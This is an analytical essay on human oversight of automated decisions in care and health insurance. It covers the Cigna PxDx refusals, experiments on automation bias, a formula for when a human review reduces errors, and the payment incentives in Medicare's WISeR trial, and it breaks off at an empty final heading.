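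A confidential channel can't conceal the nurse's identity in this home, because only one person was there to see the resident walk, but it can partly conceal the daughter's request. If an outside body reviews two randomly chosen residents a month and receives one request a quarter, only one of the seven reviews each quarter comes from a request. The manager then can't safely assume that anyone complained, as long as the reviewer asks the same broad questions each time and doesn't repeat the remark about 3 a.m.

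Since the nurse cannot be anonymous, disagreement has to become an ordinary part of her job. If the home requires the nurse on duty to record her own view of every restriction, a nurse who writes that a restriction is unnecessary is doing what her employer asked. Texas's safe harbor may be harder to use here because the law does not require the smallest employers to have a committee of nurses, and a home that fills 21 eight-hour shifts a week needs only four or five full-time nurses.

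A presumption of retaliation helps both the nurse and the resident. California law presumes retaliation if a long-term care facility treats a resident worse within 180 days of a complaint, or an employee within 120 days, unless the facility proves otherwise. Minnesota's version is weaker. If a resident shows that the home acted against him within 30 days of a complaint, the home must give evidence of another reason, and the health commissioner weighs both sides.

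Minnesota's 30-day period is too short when a review may take 90 days. If the woman in the invented case had requested a review on 17 March and received a decision on 15 June, the period would have ended on 16 April, two months before the agency learned that it had lost. The period should run from the request until some months after the decision.

The presumption works best for acts that leave a record. If the manager cancels two of the nurse's shifts, the rota shows it, and the manager has to explain why. The presumption works badly for slow answers to the resident's call bell, since "we had one nurse and she was busy" is a believable explanation on almost any night. A stricter burden of proof could then punish a home for being short of staff. It would be fairer to make the home show that it answered this resident about as quickly as the others, because only the home has the records.

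Some managers will worry that a presumption of retaliation lets residents block a justified room change by filing a complaint first. They can protect themselves by recording the reason for a change when they first consider it. The presumption should also apply to the home as an employer, so that a nurse doesn't have to defend herself personally for being slow on a bad night.

A reviewer from outside the home's line of management is essential here, because the manager who would otherwise conduct the review imposed the restriction and sets the nurse's shifts. But the reviewer leaves after an hour or two, and the resident will see the same four or five nurses for as long as he lives there. The home is too small for him to move to another wing, away from any staff who resent him, as he could in a large home.

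Somebody therefore needs to monitor his care after the request. Many call-bell systems record how long staff take to answer. Suppose his average wait rises from five minutes in the month before the request to nine in the month after, while the other residents' average rises from five to six. A busy month may account for one minute of his increase, but the home should explain the other three. The comparison needs a few weeks of calls, because one emergency can distort a single night's average. An outsider also can't tell from response times whether the nurse spoke kindly or left his water within reach.

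That requires somebody to ask him. An advocate could phone him or his daughter one, four and twelve weeks after the request to ask what has changed. At 15 minutes a call, this takes 45 minutes per request, or 90 hours a year for an agency with 120 requests. The advocate should agree with him beforehand what she may pass on, because the night staff would know who had complained if she called the manager about slow answers.

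## How often reviewers simply approve what the system recommended

Even reviewers who have nothing to fear from disagreeing may approve whatever the software recommends. For example, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

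The software, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), follows fixed rules. It compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for refusal. According to former employees, a medical director then signs the refusals in batches without opening any patient files. According to an internal scorecard, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

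Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would probably have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

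Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. On its website, Cigna describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for common, fairly cheap tests, and notes that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, argued that an ordinary medical review can cost a few hundred dollars, more than many of these claims are worth. This is a reasonable argument for letting software apply a good rule by itself, but it doesn't justify telling patients that a doctor made the decision.

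The lawsuit that followed has survived on that last point. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). It also found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. But the patients alleged that their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Judge Dale Drozd held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

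Cigna maintains that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*), and its formal answer to the lawsuit also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). By August 2026 the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask the court to certify a class, and the existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

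### Three nurses who agree

Suppose three nurses each approve the 18 hours of care in the invented case. Nurse A signs after nine seconds without opening the file, which is rubber-stamping. Nurse B reads the care worker's log and sees that the woman needed help out of bed on 9 of 14 mornings, but defers to the software because she assumes it allowed for this, which is automation bias. Nurse C phones the care worker, learns that the woman has recovered since the log was written up, and agrees because 18 hours is now right.

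All three nurses leave the same entry in the record. Nurse A may be identifiable from the time spent, but Nurse B can take as long as Nurse C. Baum and Laux distinguish between forming a judgement independently of a system and forming it through the system, and argue that a human's value as an independent check often depends on this difference. Nurse B has thought about the case, but she has used the software's answer to interpret the evidence against that answer.

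Short time limits can lead even careful reviewers to approve recommendations with little or no checking. An investigation republished by the doctors' group PNHP found that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Medical directors complained that they could not do the job well in that time. Four minutes is long enough to open a file, but perhaps not to find evidence in it that contradicts the recommendation.

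Telling Nurse B from Nurse C requires knowing the right answer, so researchers plant errors in a system's recommendations and count how many people follow them.

### Recent trials with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and 75 minutes to diagnose them, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had sound recommendations for all six cases. The other half had recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six.

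In a trial using six cases, physicians given only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given faulty recommendations in three of the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points across all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points in those. Some of the difference may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice, because the trial can't show how either group would have scored without recommendations.

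*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment that compared people using a simulated AI with people working alone. Participants classified samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample. People with the AI misclassified 32% to 35% of those samples, against 4% for people without it. In the second phase, those who had used the AI still made more errors on that type of sample (15% to 24%, against 6%). An official who has processed hundreds of a tool's recommendations may also start to repeat its mistakes, although classifying cell samples is much simpler than judging how much care someone needs.

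In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions before seeing the AI's answers and cited sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up only 23 right ones. Advice from software can therefore considerably improve people's work, even if some of it is wrong.

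Physicians were more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI's wrong answer seemed to have evidence behind it. In cases where the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the cited sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and a physician whom the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously. But a reviewer in care can easily make the same mistake when notes drafted by software seem to confirm a wrong answer about the bed.

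Nurses more closely resemble the people who sign care decisions. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment with mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half the incorrect recommendations, even though on average they trusted these less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI and mostly kept to their own judgement.

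Pathologists also seem hard to mislead. In a randomised trial, they diagnosed lung samples with and without AI, and the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that only 12 of the 120 met its strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. In radiography, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall but by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points both overall and among students.

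People do not defer to software at a single rate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them, but in other studies clinicians dismissed alerts or distrusted sound advice. How well the reviewer knows the task and whether she can check the evidence herself probably explain much of the variation. A pathologist can examine the tissue sample, but the nurse who approves 18 hours of care may have only the answers that the software used, and would then have little chance of discovering that one of them is wrong.

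### Earlier experiments on experience and explanations

Experience helps, but older research suggests that it isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

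| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still gave the wrong one more than half the time. A real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably lose its users' trust, so these figures may exaggerate the effect in practice. But staff using a good tool would also see a run of correct results followed by an error.

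Having the software explain itself may not be enough to help reviewers spot bad reasoning. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the model also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. *AI Consilium* (2026) also concludes from the experiment that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. Some highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease, which should have warned the clinicians, but they may not have known how to read such an image. This result doesn't count against explaining care decisions in plain words, because a sentence such as "she told the assessor she got up by herself that morning" is easier to check than a highlighted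 patch on an X-ray.

### Officials and caseworkers

Most of this research concerns diagnosis, whereas the people who approve care hours are often officials applying criteria. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments outside medicine, with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) reports that these professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. Some may therefore have noticed the discrimination but not thought it was their responsibility to correct it.

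In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023) found no evidence that people followed an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. This pattern, which they call selective adherence, is particularly worrying for review because a reviewer who overrides the software only for people she sympathises with would add her own bias to its errors.

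The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to resist bad advice, though the effect may fade as they forget the scandal.

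### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The strongest evidence that workers can catch a tool's errors comes from child protection call screeners who use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A technical fault caused the tool to display incorrect scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

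The screeners' decisions changed after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when it was very high and overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they could form their own view of the risk from the caller's account and the family's records. Nurse B had similar evidence in the care worker's log but explained it away.

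The screeners' decisions affected real families, which makes this evidence more persuasive than an experiment with written cases. But the screeners still followed some of the wrong scores, and errors from a technical fault may be easier to notice than errors built into a model. For example, a score wrongly at the bottom of the scale looks odd for a family with a long history of reports, while scores that are slightly too high for every poor family do not.

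*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined that kind of error over four years of screening in the same county. The researchers estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm left out. The results for accuracy were more mixed. Workers who depart from a score may correct an error or replace a good prediction with a worse one.

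### When a second look helps

A review can therefore do harm as well as good. Whether it helps on balance depends on the share *e* of recommendations that are wrong, the share *s* of these errors that the reviewer corrects, and the share *f* of correct recommendations that they change to wrong ones.

Out of 1,000 recommendations, 1,000 × *e* are wrong, and she fixes 1,000 × *s* × *e* of them. The other 1,000 × (1 − *e*) are right, and she spoils 1,000 × *f* × (1 − *e*). Review reduces the number of errors only if she fixes more than she spoils:

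*s* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. She corrects 30% of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 5% of the right ones. This removes 30 errors and adds 45, so the agency ends up with 115 errors instead of 100. Errors increase because, although she is six times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one, there are nine times as many right ones.

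The 5% is an assumption, but it is realistic to expect reviewers to correct 30% of wrong recommendations. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists gave the correct rating 20% to 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The Allegheny screeners departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones, so their *s* was greater than their *f*. Review can help only if *s* is greater than *f*, but that isn't enough if errors are rare.

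Rearranging the inequality gives the error rate above which a reviewer is worth having:

*e* > *f* / (*s* + *f*)

For this reviewer it is 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14%. So a reviewer who improves a poor tool can make a good one worse. There is some evidence that this happens. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed over a hundred studies and found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (discussed in *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026). Combining the two led to losses where AI outperformed humans and gains where it did not. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies with a similar result, which it attributes partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, so making reviewers more senior may raise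 *f* as well as *s*.

Now suppose that the same reviewer sees only contested decisions, and that half of these are wrong. Out of 1,000, she corrects 150 of the 500 wrong ones and wrongly changes 25 of the 500 right ones, which leaves 375 errors instead of 500. Review on request can therefore succeed where sign-off on every decision fails, even if the reviewer is no more skilled, because the people who ask for a review direct her to the cases most likely to be wrong.

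| Cases the reviewer sees | Wrong before | Fixed | Spoiled | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 recommendations, 10% wrong | 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 1,000 contested decisions, 50% wrong | 500 | 150 | 25 | 375 |

A person who asks for a review also brings evidence, which should help the reviewer fix more than 30% of the errors. Overturn rates suggest that real reviewers do fix more than that. The overturn rate is an average of *s* and *f*, weighted by the numbers of wrong and right decisions contested, so it can't be higher than the larger of the two. Australian reviewers changed 59% of the aged care decisions they ruled on, so they must have changed at least 59% of the wrong ones, unless they changed right ones at a higher rate than wrong ones. By the same reasoning, Medicare Advantage insurers, which reversed 81% of appealed refusals in 2024, must have fixed at least 81% of the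 wrong ones. New documents explain part of that figure, but supplying them is one of the purposes of an appeal.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious. In care, wrongly taking away ten hours of help usually does more harm than wrongly leaving ten hours in place. If the reviewer checks only proposed cuts and can only restore hours, each case she spoils gives someone unneeded help. In the first row of the table, she fixes 30 cases and spoils 45, so sign-off would do net good if ten unneeded hours did less than two-thirds as much harm as ten missing hours. This supports rules that require a clinician to review refusals but not approvals. It doesn't support a rule that a clinician satisfies in 1.2 seconds, because a reviewer who never looks has an *s* and an *f* of zero.

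### Why agreement rates mislead

Agencies often count how often reviewers agree with the software, because this number is easy to collect. An agency may present 92% agreement as proof that its tool works, while a critic may cite it as proof of rubber-stamping. It proves neither. Here are four reviewers who each see the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Fixed | Spoiled | Agrees with the software | Wrong after |
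|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Fixes 30% of errors, spoils 5% of the rest | 30 | 45 | 92.5% | 115 |
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Changes one recommendation in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 90% | 180 |

The perfect reviewer's agreement rate differs by only 2.5 percentage points from that of a reviewer who makes matters worse. The reviewer who chooses at random has the same agreement rate as the perfect reviewer but leaves 180 errors instead of none. A manager who set a target of 90% agreement could not tell these two apart, and would also push reviewers to look for reasons to disagree whether or not the software was wrong.

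The right agreement rate also depends on how often the tool is wrong. The AI in the lung pathology trial was wrong about 2.3% of the time, so a pathologist who made no errors would have agreed with it in nearly 98% of observations. If a tool were wrong a third of the time, 98% agreement would mean that reviewers were approving most of its errors. An agency that does not know its tool's error rate therefore cannot tell what agreement rate to aim for.

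Agreement rates are more useful for spotting change. If complaints triple after an agency replaces its housework rule, and the nurses still approve 97% of recommendations, the nurses are probably not examining them. It is also suspicious if reviewers agree with the software 100% of the time over thousands of cases, since no tool is perfect. But to learn how many errors a reviewer catches, the agency needs cases for which someone has worked out the right answer without seeing the software's result.

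The same caution applies to reviews on request. In the example with 1,000 contested decisions, half of them wrong, the reviewer changes 175 and upholds 825. The agency could truthfully announce that an independent human had confirmed 82.5% of the decisions people challenged. But 350 of the 825 people whose result she upheld, or 42%, would still have the wrong amount of care.

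## Designing a review in which the reviewer can disagree

Even a reviewer with full power to restore the woman's hours may approve the 18 if she has four minutes and half a file. An agency should therefore define a meaningful review by conditions that an outsider can check without guessing how hard the reviewer thought:

| Condition | What an outsider can check | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
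| Competence in this kind of care | The reviewer's licence and recent work | She has assessed older people at home in the past two years |
| Access to the file and the person | Which documents she opened and whom she spoke to | Both years' answers, the care worker's log and a visit |
| Time | Her weekly caseload | About three hours for the case |
| Authority | A written rule, and past cases in which she used it | She can set any number of hours without asking a manager |
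| No stake in the outcome | Who employs her and what raises her pay | She gains nothing by restoring or refusing hours |

A licence alone is weak evidence of competence, because a hospital doctor may never have watched someone cook with one good hand. A reviewer's authority depends on the law as well as on the employer, and training cannot create room for judgement where the law leaves none. The Commonwealth Ombudsman explains that lawmakers give officials discretion to fit decisions to unusual circumstances, and advises agencies to identify where a decision calls for judgement before automating it.

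Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives agencies a reason to fund this kind of review even when their tools are accurate. He argues that accuracy does not settle whether people accept a decision, because they also ask whether they can challenge it and have it put right. He wants an impartial second look with published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that fix the rule as well as the result. But a well-run review could win acceptance without correcting many errors, so an agency needs further measures to make sure that its reviewers catch mistakes.

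### Judging the case before seeing the recommendation

A colleague can hide the software's figure of 18 hours until the reviewer has written down how many she would give. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read X-rays with help from AI. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice took no longer over the task. They agreed with the AI less often, unfortunately even when it was right.

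Suppose hiding the AI's recommendation from a reviewer raises the share of errors she fixes from 30% to 50%, but also raises the share of correct results she wrongly changes from 5% to 10%. Among 1,000 contested decisions, half of them wrong, she would leave 300 errors instead of 375. Among 1,000 ordinary recommendations, 100 of them wrong, she would leave 140 errors instead of 115. Hiding the recommendation is therefore better suited to reviews that people request than to routine sign-off.

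Having a reviewer answer before she sees the AI's answer can't stop her from changing her mind for a bad reason. The dermatology physicians in the trial by Chanda and colleagues answered first and still abandoned 23 correct answers after seeing the AI's. But an agency that keeps the reviewer's first and final answers on file can see each change and ask for the reason.

In practice the reviewer will often know the number, because the woman will start the phone call by saying they have cut her to 18 hours. The reviewer should therefore record hours for each activity separately. A remembered total is less likely to influence an estimate of how long it takes to help someone wash than an estimate of her overall hours.

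### A new reviewer who meets the person

Someone who approved the 18 hours has a reason to defend them, so a different person should do the review, though that alone may achieve little. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal of Nick van Terheyden's blood test, and only an outside doctor found the test justified. This single case shows that a new reviewer can repeat the first one's mistake if she has the same employer and the same limited information in the file. In a small office, she may also work beside the colleague she has to contradict.

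A conversation can supply facts that the file lacks. On a visit, the reviewer can ask the woman to show how she gets out of bed, which is better evidence than asking her whether she can. But the visit may fall on a good day, and some people pretend to manage because they are proud or afraid of being sent to a nursing home. The reviewer can check for both by asking the care worker who comes every morning.

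Meeting people also gives the reviewer's sympathies more chance to influence her decision. In the Dutch experiments on selective adherence, people sometimes followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, and a reviewer may likewise find a charming woman more believable than a rude one. The reviewer should write down what she saw, such as "needed two attempts and held the wardrobe", before deciding what it means.

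### Written reasons and smaller caseloads

If reviewers must give reasons only when they disagree with the software, a tired reviewer can finish sooner by agreeing. Requiring reasons for agreement too removes that shortcut, but the requirement is easy to satisfy badly. In March 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) complained of blank or incomplete decision letters from Virtix Health, a company that checks treatment requests for Medicare, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. One remedy is to require the reviewer to cite at least one observation that the software did not have. A reviewer who can't do this has only reread the software's inputs.

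A cap on caseload protects the time these reviews need. A reviewer who has 30 hours a week for cases that take three hours each can review ten a week. The complaints of Cigna's medical directors about four-minute reviews are the best argument for a cap. But a cap without more reviewers lengthens the queue, and a manager can evade it by relabelling some reviews as "quick checks". The agency should cap the number of cases a reviewer receives and set no target for the number she finishes, since the fastest way to meet such a target is to approve the decisions under review.

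### Planting known errors

An agency can plant mistakes to find out how many its reviewers catch, which none of these measures shows. An experienced assessor prepares a file with a deliberate mistake, such as an assessment of "manages alone" when the log records help every morning. A manager then adds the file to the real cases and counts how many reviewers notice the mistake.

Airport security has long tested screeners with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards whether she missed one. Such tests can mislead because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of target objects when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An agency that plants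 errors in half of its test files may therefore overestimate how alert its reviewers are on an ordinary day.

A few planted files are enough to expose a reviewer who never looks. If a reviewer catches a share *s* of errors, the chance that she misses all of *n* planted ones is:

(1 − *s*)*ⁿ*

A reviewer who catches 60% of planted errors would miss five out of five only 1% of the time, so one who misses all five almost certainly has a lower catch rate. But a reviewer who catches 30% would miss all five 17% of the time, so five files aren't enough to reliably distinguish her from one who signs everything. Measuring a reviewer's skill takes far more files. If she finds 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

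The agency also needs planted files in which the recommendation is correct but looks odd. Otherwise a reviewer could get full marks by changing every recommendation.

Five test files of three hours each would take 15 of a reviewer's 1,380 hours a year, about 1%. Making the files convincing is harder, because a good reviewer will phone the person in the file, who doesn't exist. The agency could ask a retired care worker to play that person, or test only the paper stage and learn less. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. If the agency warns them after a single miss, they will focus on spotting the fake files instead of the errors in real ones.

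### Checking a random sample

A second reviewer can re-examine some finished cases without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. Unlike a planted file, a real case has no known correct answer, so a disagreement shows only that at least one reviewer is wrong. Two nurses who trained together may also agree because they make the same mistake.

The sample must include decisions that reviewers upheld. American disability insurance shows how checks can become one-sided. The law requires the Social Security Administration to check at least half of state agencies' awards before paying them, and sets no such quota for refusals. That protects public money, but an examiner who worries that a colleague will find fault with her work has less to fear from refusing a claim.

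Small samples reliably reveal only large problems. Suppose an agency re-examines 12 of its 120 reviews a year. If 42% of the upheld decisions were wrong, as in the last section's example, 12 upheld cases would almost certainly include at least one error. If 5% were wrong, there would be a 54% chance of finding none.

Outsiders can also audit decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' memo on Medicaid proposes Nursing-Led AI Audit Brigades. Nurses from outside the insurer would be competent to judge a decision and would have no share in any savings from it. Auditors should also be able to reopen a case, because counting a wrongful refusal does not help the person who was refused.

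### Publishing the results

The last measure is to publish overturn rates and review times, so that people can judge whether a review is worth requesting and outsiders can spot an agency that upholds everything. A manager embarrassed by a high overturn rate may press reviewers to uphold more decisions, or settle strong cases informally before they count toward the rate. Agencies should also publish withdrawals, informal settlements and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. For review times, the slowest tenth of cases matters more than the average.

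Without a duty to publish, people may have to go to court for such figures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records of WISeR, Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation. Among them was a status report that mentioned a request still unanswered after 83 days, although CMS's own standard was 72 hours.

### How Medicare pays the companies in WISeR

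WISeR is an example of a review in which the reviewer's employer has a stake in the outcome. Since January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have had to choose between asking for approval before certain treatments and having the claim checked before Medicare pays. Six technology companies do the checking. The treatments include steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. CMS regards them as prone to waste or fraud, and they can hurt patients who don't need them.

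CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains what a company earns when it refuses a request that does not meet Medicare's criteria. CMS starts with the average cost of the treatment in the region, applies a discount, gives the company a percentage of the rest, and adjusts that sum for quality. Suppose, for illustration, that the average cost is $1,000, the discount leaves $900, and the company's share is 15%. Before the quality adjustment, the company would earn $135 for refusing the request and nothing for approving it.

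By contrast, CMS pays Medicare's ordinary contractors for what their reviews cost, whatever the result. This is according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

CMS has tried to remove the reward for wrongful refusals. A company isn't paid, or has to return the payment, if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal. It gets one payment per patient for each treatment, no matter how often it refuses, and bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and lowers the pay of companies that are slow or inaccurate.

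These safeguards work well only when doctors persist after a refusal. Suppose each clinical review costs the company $50, and a wrongly refused doctor either gives up or resubmits once and wins. If the company makes $85 when he gives up and loses $100 when he resubmits, wrongful refusals are profitable whenever more than 54% of doctors give up. About 88% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024 were not appealed, but resubmitting a request is easier than appealing, so fewer doctors may give up here.

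The quality adjustment is also small, since low scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%, according to the reporting guide that EFF obtained. A company that lost the full 10% for refusing too much would still earn more if the extra refusals had raised the total on which it is paid by more than about 11%. CMS can also withhold payment or expel a company, which is a much more serious threat if companies believe CMS will do it.

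Paying a review company from savings gives it a financial reason to look hard for waste, whereas a company that earned the same fee for every review could simply approve everything. It would be better to pay for each review whatever its result and add a bonus for accuracy, which outside clinicians could measure with planted errors and random samples. A home care agency should likewise never pay a reviewer, or the supplier of its software, according to the hours they save.

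### What the clinicians do

Software may approve a WISeR request by itself, and CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes automatic approval as the aim wherever possible. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. After a refusal, the patient's doctor may resubmit the request any number of times and ask each time to discuss it with a clinician at the company.

Formally, the clinician is qualified and authorized to disagree with the software. But she works for a company that earns money from refusals, even if her own salary doesn't depend on them. The payment rules set no minimum time for her review, while the company loses money if it answers late. The discussion is with the doctor rather than the patient, and it comes only after a refusal.

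### WISeR's first year

About a month before the trial began, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Between January and March, CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) published the letters, along with more than 800 pages of records, in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. According to Hanson, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, and Zyter, the Arizona company, had sent no letters. Zyter blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical review. Genzeon, the New Jersey company, took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes.

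Two companies alone refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. CMS questioned these "denial patterns" in its letter to Virtix. CMS chose these treatments because it believed that many patients were getting them needlessly, so a high refusal rate does not prove that the refusals were wrong. The delays are harder to defend. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. In feedback on Innovaccer that EFF obtained, medical providers described patients crying in pain while they waited. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous", while officials argued that prior authorisation reduces fraud and contains costs.

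It has certainly reduced treatment. Neprash and Barnett compared health records from the six states with those from other states, in a study that JAMA published in October. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises the changes over the first six months:

| Treatments | WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
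| Other treatments in WISeR | −22% | −4% |
| Treatments that CMS planned to include but did not | −2% | +5% |

The last row makes a coincidence less likely. If doctors in the six states had been doing fewer procedures anyway, the treatments CMS left out should have fallen sharply too, but they did not change significantly. The effect faded from the first quarter to the second, perhaps because doctors learned to document their requests better or because some patients had only postponed treatment.

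The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they went without. A careful company and one that refused requests at random could both have produced the drop in use. To tell them apart, CMS could give outside clinicians a random sample of refusals, with the company's conclusion removed, and publish how often they disagree with the company.

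The WISeR trial's legal and political position is uncertain. In May, GAO concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the trial, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that left WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026. CMS has already delayed including two of the planned treatments, one of them deep brain stimulation, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

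KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* expected a modest effect in the first year because few patients use the treatments the model covers. The effect could grow if the model expands, and a planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Waiting several weeks for these would do far more harm than it does for most of the treatments covered now.

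### AI as an aid to the reviewer

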